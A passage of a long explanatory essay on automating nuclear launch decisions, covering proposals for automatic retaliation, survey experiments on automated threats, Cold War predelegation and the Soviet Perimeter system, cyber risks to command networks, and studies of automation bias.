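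Stealthy cruise missiles pose a different problem. They fly low and take winding routes to avoid radar, so they might go undetected until it is too late. Neither an automatic system nor the president could respond to an attack that no sensor had picked up. This is an argument for better sensors, and perhaps for AI that finds faint signals in their data, but not for letting software launch a strike.

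#### What if the president is dead?

A stronger argument concerns decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation. A machine that could retaliate without them would remove an enemy's temptation to try it. The backup command posts and the vice president's football serve the same purpose, but a well-planned attack might destroy or cut off so many of them that surviving submarines would never receive the order to retaliate.

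Yet protecting against decapitation does not require a faster order, because a system built for that purpose can wait until nuclear weapons have exploded and the leaders have stopped answering. The Soviet dead hand worked roughly this way. Waiting rules out most of the false alarms that have occurred so far, since none of them involved an explosion. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would act on a warning, while the president might still be alive and able to decide. They emphasise that, unlike the Soviet system, theirs would determine the response from its own assessment of the attack. Relying on that assessment makes the system faster but also much easier to set off by mistake.

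#### Deciding calmly beforehand

Lowther and McGiffin's most original argument is that a president would make better decisions in advance than by deciding for the first time in a few minutes, while aides rushed him to a bunker. Under their proposal, a new president would go through many possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each, with time to ask questions and change his mind. They are probably right that this would be better, but a president could do all of it without an automatic system, by taking part in exercises, discussing the options, and writing down what he preferred.

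They write that their approach avoids giving AI the authority to decide, since the president has already chosen. This is only half true, because the president would have chosen how to respond to a certain kind of attack, but the machine would decide whether that attack had taken place. People had to get that second question right in 1960 and 1979. Officers in 1960 doubted the alarm partly because Khrushchev was in New York, which a president listing scenarios in advance might not have thought of.

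The real attack might also not closely match any scenario on the list. For example, the president might have chosen responses to a large Russian attack and a small North Korean one, but the sensors might then detect six missiles from an unidentified submarine. The software would have to pick the closest scenario, and a wrong choice could mean attacking the wrong country. In manual mode the president could reject the suggestion, although he might find that hard when the computer was showing him his own earlier decision.

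#### Several algorithms that must agree

To prevent errors, Lowther and McGiffin would give each task to several algorithms of different designs. Data would move forward only if all the algorithms agreed, and otherwise a person would step in. They compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up.

Requiring several algorithms to agree, like requiring satellites and radars to agree, works well only if their mistakes are unrelated. If each of three algorithms mistook one harmless event in 100 for an attack, and their errors were independent, all three would make the same mistake only once in a million events. But if a tenth of those errors came from bad data that reached all three, they would agree on a false attack about once in 1,000 events. Using different algorithms does not help when the data they all receive is wrong, as it was in November 1979.

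Having a person step in when the algorithms disagree is sensible, but it leaves people to decide the hardest cases with less time. The system would then be fastest when the evidence was clear and a president needed the least help.

#### The alternatives

Lowther and McGiffin compared automatic retaliation with three other ways to deal with shorter warning:

1. Build forces that could survive a first strike and respond afterwards, for example by moving missiles around on roads and railways.
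2. Improve intelligence about an enemy's preparations, and attack first if he seemed about to strike.
3. Place American missiles near an adversary's borders or coasts, so that its leaders had equally little time and might agree to arms control.

If the United States attacked first on a mistaken warning, it would start a war, and placing missiles near an adversary's borders would make that adversary's false alarms more dangerous. Forces that can survive a first strike look much better. Lowther and McGiffin object that this option would mean accepting many American deaths in that strike and radically changing a modernisation programme then expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The cost is a real objection, but the deaths are a weaker one, because an automatic launch would not stop missiles already in the air. Both approaches can save lives only by deterring the attack, and forces that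 can wait do not have to act on an unconfirmed warning.

Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, two other specialists, wanted a more careful debate. They complained about people who dismiss AI in nuclear command as crazy, and also about vague calls for an "automated strategic response system", in a passage that Lowther and McGiffin quote. The second article answers part of that complaint by describing the two modes and the agreement rule, but it does not estimate how often the system might fail.

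### Would a machine's threat be more believable?

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power may look like a bluff, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling answered that a leader can make "the threat that leaves something to chance", by letting the danger grow until he might no longer be able to control it. The usual comparison is a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window will probably win, if the other driver sees him do it and still has time to turn.

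Automatic launch commits a country to carrying out its nuclear threat, because a president may hesitate over the consequences when the time comes and a computer will not. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find such threats more convincing, using three experiments in Britain with predictions registered in advance.

All three used the same story. In 2030 Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other a computer will launch automatically if Russia's warning system detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that the threat is real. Participants then estimated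 the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support Britain joining an attack.

| Sample | Design | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each person read one version | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% without |
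| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Each person read one version, with milder wording | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | Each MP read both versions, in random order | About 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

In the first experiment, the automated version included a statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from the second experiment because it might have exaggerated the difference. Automation still made the threat more believable, but no longer had a clear effect on whether people wanted to back down.

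The MPs thought nuclear use was equally likely in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

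In the first experiment, automation also raised people's estimate of the chance of an accidental Russian launch by more than 13 percentage points. This is a drawback, but it may also help whoever is making the threat, since fear of an accident may persuade the other side to give in. The MPs' estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly with automation.

The results show that automation can affect how people respond to a threat, but not that it would work in a real crisis. Participants knew the threat was real because it was part of the short story they read. A real government would have to work out whether the machine existed, whether someone had switched it on, and whether its owner could secretly switch it off. The sample of MPs was small, and each MP could see that the two versions differed only in who controlled the launch, which may have influenced their answers.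 Even among the public, between 42% and 47% of participants in the first experiment supported defying Putin.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, summarises the findings as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The two effects appeared together only in the first of the three experiments. The article presents the results as a warning about what Russia or another country might be tempted to do, and does not recommend that anyone build such a system.

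The findings do little to support an American dead hand. The experiment involved an offensive threat by a country trying to keep territory it had invaded. Such threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be irrational. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States is already much easier to believe, and surviving submarines could carry it out, so a machine would add less credibility. It might add more to a threat to use nuclear weapons over an ally or after a cyberattack, but in those cases a president would also most want to be able to change his mind.

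Another danger is that both sides automate their launch systems. If both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels, neither can swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems caused the stock market to lose about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The market recovered, but two automatic launch systems reacting to each other could do far more damage before anyone understood what was happening, and no one could reverse it.

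### How rarely the machine would have to fail

Automatic retaliation might make an attack less likely, but it would add the risk that the machine launches by mistake. A simple calculation shows how reliable it would have to be. Let *r* be the yearly probability of a nuclear attack without the system, *s* the share of that risk that the system removes by deterring the attacker, and *m* the yearly probability of a mistaken launch. When these probabilities are small, the yearly risk of nuclear war with the system is about (1 − *s*)*r* + *m*. This is lower than *r* only if:

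*m* < *sr*

Suppose the risk of an attack is 0.1% a year and the system halves it. The system will still increase the total risk of war unless its chance of launching by mistake is below 0.05% a year, which is an average of once in 2,000 years.

The numbers are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Yearly risk of attack | System removes 10% of the risk | System removes 50% | System removes 90% |
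|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | once in 100,000 years | once in 20,000 years | once in about 11,000 years |
| 0.1% | once in 10,000 years | once in 2,000 years | once in about 1,100 years |
| 1% | once in 1,000 years | once in 200 years | once in about 110 years |

The case for the machine is strongest when an attack is likely and the machine would do a lot to deter it. The 10% column, or an even lower figure, fits the view that submarines already deter almost any attacker. There is no good evidence for any particular figure. The survey experiments cannot provide one because they measured attitudes to an invasion of Estonia rather than the chance of an attack on the United States.

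A defender of automation could reply that people might also launch by mistake. If the machine removed that risk, this should count as a benefit. If the yearly risk of a mistaken human launch were 0.05%, for example, the machine in the main example could fail once in 1,000 years and still break even. But Lowther and McGiffin's system would not remove all of the human risk, because the president could still order a launch himself.

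If there were one serious false alarm every ten years, the machine could launch in response to no more than 1 in 200 of them to meet the standard. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, when there were four in 18 months, the limit would be about 1 in 5,300.

An automatic system would be easier to justify if it were switched on only in a crisis, as Lowther and McGiffin suggest. If the chance of an attack during a crisis were 1% and the system halved it, the system would break even with a 1 in 200 chance of a mistaken launch during that crisis. That standard is much easier to meet than one mistaken launch in 2,000 years, but false alarms are also most likely in a crisis, and an adversary might take the switch to automatic as a sign that the United States was about to attack.

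It would be very hard to prove that a machine met either standard. To be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one mistaken launch in 2,000 years, engineers would need to see it run for about 6,000 years without one. They could simulate those years quickly, but the simulations would include only the kinds of false alarm that someone had thought of. No one at NORAD seems to have planned for a chip failure like the one in June 1980.

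## Systems that have already shortened or removed human steps

Both nuclear superpowers have at times arranged for a strike to go ahead without some of the people who would normally order it or carry it out. The United States let commanders act without the president, while the Soviet Union relied more on machines. Both feared that an attack would kill their leaders or cut them off before they could order retaliation.

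### Orders for a war without a president

In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no quick way to send a president's order to distant forces. President Eisenhower therefore authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation. Knight-Boyle traces it to April 1956, when Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the country. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him or had no time to try.

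In a summary for President Johnson, which the National Security Archive has published, Bundy explained that commanders could decide for themselves whether there was time to call the president when the weapons would explode in the upper atmosphere or at sea. They had less freedom when the weapons would kill many civilians.

Predelegation meant that an enemy could not prevent retaliation just by killing the president. But in January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Blair (2014) writes in *MAD Fiction* that Kennedy neither renewed Eisenhower's instructions nor revoked them. General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command during the Cuban Missile Crisis, was certain he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with Kennedy.

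According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), the instructions had the code name Furtherance by March 1964. They called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The strike would have gone ahead even if the attack was an accident or used only conventional weapons, and even if one of the two countries was not involved. Knight-Boyle dates orders of this kind to 1957.

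Officials were also unsure who should take over from a missing president. According to notes from a meeting that March, power would go to the vice president and then to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The United States had no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

On 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers interrupted their discussions of the Vietnam War to ask him to change the orders. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford proposed three changes:

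1. Commanders could strike either the Soviet Union or China instead of both, and could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental.
2. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
3. They would have two documents instead of one. Burr explains that the second summarised American agreements with other countries about nuclear weapons.

Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the old orders "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

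The reason for the delay is unclear. For several years, the main war plan had allowed a president to spare China. Burr suggests that the growth of Soviet nuclear forces had made a limited response more attractive, since a full strike would provoke an equally devastating reply. The surviving documents do not explain what Johnson's advisers meant by "limited".

Furtherance is the closest American precedent for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal that a president choose the response to an attack in advance. People would have carried it out, but their orders were much the same whatever had happened. Officials had years to think about these orders in peacetime, yet they left in place a rule that could have destroyed a country that had not attacked. This weakens the argument that decisions made calmly beforehand will be better. A commander might have noticed the mistake and held back, but a computer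 following the same rule would not.

Later administrations gradually took back the authority that earlier ones had delegated. Knight-Boyle writes that the last formal delegation, which let NORAD's commander use small nuclear weapons in air defence under strict conditions, appears to have ended in 1992. Kehler told her that officials had come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications also made delegation less necessary.

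Predelegation may not have ended completely. Blair presumed in 1993 that it was still in effect, and Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not settle the question. Knight-Boyle's conclusion that it has ended is more recent and draws on interviews with former officials, so it is probably right. But the original instructions stayed secret for decades, and any new ones would probably be secret too.

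### SAGE and air defence

In 1958, the Air Force began using the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer network, to defend North America against bombers. Before SAGE, radar operators reported aircraft by telephone and others plotted their positions by hand. SAGE's computers collected the radar data over telephone lines, combined them into one picture and calculated where a fighter should go to meet a bomber. They could send steering commands to a fighter's autopilot, and they guided the Bomarc, an unmanned interceptor that could carry a nuclear warhead.

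The system was called "semi-automatic" because officers at the consoles still decided which aircraft were hostile and which weapons to use. But Eisenhower had already authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons without asking him. An officer could therefore have approved a nuclear explosion over North America based on a computer's picture. The National Security Archive describes this kind of defensive use as "almost automatic".

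SAGE made air defence much faster, but by the time the network was complete, in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles, which SAGE could not stop. The Air Force closed the last SAGE centres in the early 1980s.

### Rockets that carried the launch order

The Emergency Rocket Communications System was a backup for sending the launch order if an attack destroyed other communications. Six Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Once launched, they would broadcast the order to forces over a very large area.

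Blair explains that the rockets still depended on the people who sent the order. An airborne command post would send the order to the missile crews. The crews controlling the six rockets would then record themselves reading it aloud and fire the rockets. The aircraft could also load a message and fire the rockets itself, but this was less reliable.

The system extended the reach of an order without removing the people who checked it, so it helped "always" with little harm to "never". The Air Force retired it in 1991.

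### A timer in place of a second vote

Two of a squadron's five crews must normally vote to launch its 50 missiles, but Blair writes that one crew's vote can launch them all after a delay if the other crews are dead or none of the survivors vetoes it. A timer replaces the second vote so that the missiles remain usable even if an attack destroys four of the five launch centres.

The squadron is as reliable as if it needed only one vote, provided the timer has time to run out and the crews that fail do not cast a veto. But the other crews have to act to stop a launch they disagree with, instead of just declining to join it, which moves them from being in the loop to being on the loop. The delay gives them time to act, and a rogue crew would still need the unlock code.

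### Faster consoles for the crews

Missile crews now work at consoles called REACT, for Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting. Strategic Air Command asked for them in August 1986, partly to shorten the crews' reaction time because of a growing Soviet threat, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. The command also wanted to retarget its missiles quickly against new Soviet missiles carried on trucks and trains.

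The earlier equipment took 30 or 40 minutes to give missiles new targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* reports that new consoles, which cost $650 million, reduced this to a few minutes. The consoles also combine messages from several communications networks and pass instructions to the part that controls the missiles. Before that, crews had to read printed messages that were notoriously smudged, according to *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*.

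REACT kept both officers, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* points out that a single person still cannot launch a missile. The consoles mainly took over reading, copying and entering data. This was sensible, because people make mistakes in such work under pressure. But a fault in software that all the launch centres use could affect every crew at once, whereas two tired officers in different centres would rarely misread a message in the same way.

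REACT saved the most time in changing targets before a launch. Payne writes in *The Minuteman III legacy* that it also significantly shortened the launch itself, but the crews' part of a launch takes only a couple of minutes even now. Like faster planning, faster retargeting is most useful in a long crisis or a limited war.

### The end of the floppy disks

In June 2019 the Air Force switched from eight-inch floppy disks to solid-state storage in the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, a network that carries messages from nuclear command centres to the forces. The system had been fully operational since January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*.

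Ending the use of floppy disks attracted a lot of attention, but it did not remove a human step. PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* notes that the 1970s IBM Series/1 computer stayed in service. The main reason to replace such equipment is that it is hard to maintain. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* cites a 2016 GAO finding that the system cost about $75 million a year to maintain, largely because spare parts were hard to find.

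Its age also had an advantage, because an isolated system gives an attacker fewer ways in. The officer in charge told reporters, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address" (an internet address), according to The Washington Times (2019). That is too strong, since compromised parts are still a risk.

### Perimeter

The Soviet leadership did not want to let commanders decide to use nuclear weapons. Blair writes that the idea contradicted a political culture in which control came from the top. Instead, the leaders dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, a system often called the "Dead Hand", to order retaliation if they died.

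Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described Perimeter after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed important details. In a nuclear war it would work as follows:

1. The General Staff, the Soviet high command, switches the system on by sending a message with part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at a radio station detects that it has lost contact with the General Staff and that nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
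3. The equipment puts together a launch order and sends it to special communications rockets.
4. These rockets launch automatically and broadcast the order for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields.
5. The nuclear missiles launch without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet military tested part of this on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual. The first was a communications rocket, which relayed a launch order to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it could not show whether the sensors would recognise a real attack, because no nuclear weapons had exploded.

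#### Was it ever fully automatic?

Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" at the radio station, and that everything else was automatic. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who served in the Soviet rocket forces and on the General Staff, gave a different impression in a 2009 article in *Wired*. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the article, the system passed the authority to retaliate to one man in a hidden bunker and was less automatic than the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

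Both accounts put people in the bunker, but they differ on whether those people were supposed to use their judgement. If their job was only to complete a procedure when the equipment signalled, they had no real say in the launch. If they could refuse, Perimeter was closer to American predelegation, except that a duty officer, rather than a senior general, would make the decision. He would know that nuclear weapons had exploded and that Moscow was not answering, but probably not who had attacked or why. Even in Blair's more automatic version, the General Staff would have to switch the system on first.

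#### Why its builders thought it would make war less likely

Yarynich argued that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If they knew retaliation was certain, they would not have to launch on the first warning. Zheleznyakov, another Russian source in the *Wired* article, said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the passage.

The earlier formula for deciding whether to launch or wait supports this argument. If a system like Perimeter removed nine-tenths of the harm from waiting, a leader who would otherwise have needed to be 91% sure of an attack before launching would need to be 99% sure. The system could have this effect even if it were secret, because the leaders it was meant to calm knew about it. Secrecy would make it much less useful for deterring the United States, which would not know it existed.

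Waiting for nuclear explosions also makes Perimeter much safer than a machine that launches on warning. But Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know and would rise in a crisis, when the General Staff would be most likely to switch the system on. For example, if one of Russia's own weapons then exploded by accident and a communications fault followed, the equipment might detect both of the signs it checks for.

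Perimeter's record is only weak evidence that it is safe. It entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Even if it had been switched on the whole time, 41 years without a mistaken launch would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 7% a year. It has probably been switched on for much less time, which makes the evidence even weaker.

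#### What is known of it now

Perimeter probably still exists. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the Russian rocket forces, told the Russian weekly *Zvezda* that the system was working and had been improved, according to a translation by Russian Defense Policy. He was less confident about what it could achieve, saying that by the time it was needed, Russia could launch only the few missiles that had survived the first strike.

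Yesin did not say what the improvements were. There is no reliable public account of how much of the system is now automatic, or whether a person in the bunker could stop it.

### Launch commands that bypass the crews

Perimeter could launch missiles, including those on trucks, without any action by their crews. Blair writes that it might bypass commanders in the field completely. It was designed for a war in which the leadership in Moscow no longer responded, but he and Yarynich have also described links that would let the General Staff send launch commands directly to the missiles while the leadership was still in control. These links are the closest known precedent for a direct computerised order.

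Remote launch controls suited the Soviet system well. Local crews could not delay or refuse a launch, and the leadership did not have to trust them with the power to launch on their own. The General Staff could also fire the missiles more quickly, because it did not have to wait for each crew to check a message and turn its keys.

This removed every check below the General Staff. If a mistaken or forged command got past the General Staff's own controls, no one else could stop it before it reached the missiles.

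The links also differ from the American proposal for the president to launch missiles from a secure device, because they run from a military headquarters and so keep officers between the political leader and the weapons. Blair wrote in 1993 that the military physically held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, as in the United States. Bypassing the crews therefore gives more power to the officers at the top, not necessarily to the elected leader.

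These links show that engineers can build a system for sending orders directly, but not that such a system is safe. There is no public record of how often the links have failed in tests or whether anyone has ever nearly used them by mistake.

### How far artificial intelligence has come

Artificial intelligence already helps American officers monitor threats, but officials do not claim that it can order a launch. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes mostly "narrow" AI, which performs one kind of task and cannot apply what it has learned to another. Much of it follows fixed rules written by people. Newer systems, such as large language models, learn patterns from data.

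It is easy to confuse tools that the military uses with research and plans:

| Stage | Example | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Rule-based early-warning software | Identifies missile launches and calculates flight paths for people to check |
| In use | Pathfinder, a NORAD program | Combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture |
| Research | Machine learning at the Army Research Laboratory | Aims to improve awareness of a battlefield when computing and communications are limited; not a nuclear system |
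| Aspiration | STRATCOM's plans for AI | Would speed up human decisions |
| Aspiration | Neuman's proposal for routing messages | Would find the safest path for the president's order |

Pathfinder is probably the most important of these systems, because it affects what officers see during an alert. It combines data that NORAD previously kept in separate systems, and Mishra and Reiner report that this has helped operators assess threats faster. But officers still need access to the separate data, which they used to recognize the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

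STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress suggests that machine learning was still some way from adoption in nuclear systems. The command wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting it and said that it needed data scientists with the right expertise. It also repeated the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly.

Mishra and Reiner published their account in September 2025, and much of this work is secret, so the military may have gone further by late 2026. They expect AI to become more common in nuclear command, but note that nuclear planners have traditionally preferred software whose reasoning people can follow and verify, and which always gives the same answer to the same input. Many newer learning systems do not meet that standard, so the military will probably use them in maintenance and intelligence work well before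 anyone connects them to a launch order.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

Early on 23 October 2010, a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of its Minuteman missiles, about a ninth of the country's land-based force. VICE News, which reviewed the base's telephone transcripts, reports that an officer woke a colonel with the news, first assuring him that "nothing has inadvertently launched and nobody is dead".

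The squadron's five launch centres normally take turns sending electronic queries to the missiles, which report their condition. One centre had started sending them at the wrong time. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the result was like 50 people trying to speak at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. General Frank Klotz explained in the magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* that the crews restored contact after about 45 minutes by finding the faulty centre and shutting it down.

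The cause was a circuit card, installed by a maintenance worker about ten hours earlier, that was not fully in its slot. Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* gives the gap as an eighth of an inch, and VICE News gives a sixteenth. The same problem had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had not carried out all the recommendations that followed. One was to lay a straightedge across the cards to check that they were level.

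Officials said the public was never in danger. Cronk (2010) reports in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* that security teams took several hours to check all 50 sites and that investigators found no sign of sabotage. An airborne command post could have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it. But VICE News reports that while the missiles were out of contact, the crews could not have stopped an unauthorised attempt to launch them.

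This was an equipment failure, not a cyberattack, but it shows how one small fault can disable several backups. The five launch centres are supposed to be able to replace one another. Because they shared a communications system, a loose card in one centre cut off communications for all five.

A failure caused deliberately could be much more dangerous than a random fault of the same kind, because an enemy would choose when it happened. If a squadron lost contact at random for 45 minutes once a year, an unrelated nuclear attack that year would have only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of beginning during the outage.

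### What networks change

Old nuclear equipment often had its own wires and did only one job. Networked equipment can share data and accept software updates, which makes it faster and easier to maintain. But each connection is another path for an intruder or a fault, and an update can put the same error into many machines at once. Problems may also be harder to diagnose.

In 2016 Werner Dahm, who chaired the Air Force's scientific advisory board, said that future nuclear weapons systems would be "network-connected". James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told VICE News that it was impossible to protect networked devices completely, and that he did not see the advantage of connecting them. A 2017 Pentagon report advised that new nuclear systems should not be "networked by default".

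Keeping a system off the internet makes it safer but does not fully protect it. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet. Experts think someone carried it in on an infected USB stick. Andrew Futter, who studies cyber threats to nuclear weapons, worries that modernisation will produce systems their own operators do not understand. The crews at Warren could solve their problem by shutting down one launch centre, but a software fault spread across a large network might be much harder to find in the few minutes a president has to decide.

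Experts disagree about how vulnerable the present forces are. After the Warren failure, President Barack Obama ordered a review, called Red Domino, of whether someone could hack into the nuclear arsenal. Blair claimed the review found that a cyberattack could disable the Minuteman missiles. Robert Morris, a retired colonel, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". The review is secret, so outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Morris had direct knowledge of it because he helped write it.

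Other evidence suggests that the military has not tested its systems enough to be confident in them. Borja, a researcher at Stanford University, cites a finding by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board that no one had yet done a full cyber inspection of the nuclear forces beyond the land-based missiles. In 2017 the board called for an immediate programme to certify the nuclear forces and NC3 against cyberattack, including sabotage by insiders and through suppliers. GAO reported in 2018 that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of new weapon systems, mostly undetected. That report covered weapons in general, so it does not prove that nuclear weapons have the same weaknesses.

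At least once, a cyber risk led the military to add a human step. In the 1990s a secret Pentagon investigation found that an outsider might be able to take control of part of the network that sends launch orders to submarines. Blair writes that the Navy overhauled its procedures so that crews would no longer act immediately on a launch order that arrived without warning. The Air Force did not make the same change for its missile crews, because a delay might leave the missiles in their silos when an attack arrived.

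## Experiments on human and AI judgement in nuclear crises

Keeping a person in the launch process helps prevent a mistaken launch only if that person can recognise a mistake. Researchers have studied this kind of judgement using virtual reality, aircraft-spotting tasks and war games between AI models, and two friendly-fire accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq provide evidence from combat. In none of these cases did people and machines judge the same nuclear warnings, so they are better evidence of the mistakes each makes than of which is more reliable.

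### Playing the president

The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president during a warning of a missile attack. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt ran it between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They carried out one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner and Kütt released transcripts of the participants' actions and of interviews with them afterwards in *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025).

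American procedure assumes that a president will weigh the consequences of each option, even with missiles on the way. The results cast doubt on whether any president would do this, according to a seminar summary from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. That fits President Carter's experience in 1977, when he could not tell whose advice he was hearing.

But the participants were not presidents, and they knew that no one would die. To show that the time pressure caused their behaviour, an experiment would also have to give a similar group longer to decide. Even if people choose badly under pressure, a computer would not necessarily choose better. The finding supports giving the president more time at least as well as it supports replacing him with a computer.

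People can also favour nuclear use when they are not under attack. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, described in Scientific American, participants considered a nuclear strike on Iran that would save 20,000 American troops. About 56% approved if it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% approved if it would kill two million. Around 59% said they would support a president who ordered the strike in either case. The survey was about an imaginary war, but it is a reason not to assume that ordinary human feeling would stop a launch.

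The options people are shown also affect what they choose. According to The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people choose not to launch when "no launch" is listed, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. Software that showed the president only the strike that best matched an attack, as in Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode, could therefore influence his decision without making it for him.

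### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is hard to study in nuclear command, so researchers have used simpler military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy.

After five practice rounds, participants did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some rounds had no recommendation. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

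Participants were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested. Their knowledge of AI also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn call the pattern Dunning-Kruger-like, meaning that people who know a little are the most overconfident.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

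| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row understates automation bias because it also counts rounds in which the advice was right. The third row includes only wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds. Even then, the cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI's wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was less tested. The young people in the public sample showed almost no such difference.

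The results are encouraging for military training, but the experiment cannot show that training caused them. The cadets were much better at the task, while the public group did barely better than chance in practice. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI. Kahn and her colleagues suggest running the experiment with older officers, who might do better or worse.

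The last row of the table should be read with even more caution. Kahn and colleagues call the behavior it counts "algorithm aversion", meaning that people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They admit that people might also keep an answer because they are confident in it. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore probably includes many rounds in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to switch, which makes it weak evidence that people distrust machines.

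An officer judging a missile warning would have colleagues, several sources of data and more than ten seconds. But participants in the easier rounds could see everything they needed to check the advice, and an officer looking at a computer's summary of a missile attack might not be able to. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is the other main form of automation bias.

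### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this difference contributed to two friendly-fire losses in the invasion of Iraq.

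In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then added a human step. They kept the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone switched them to ready. This should have given people a second look at each target, but it failed within days:

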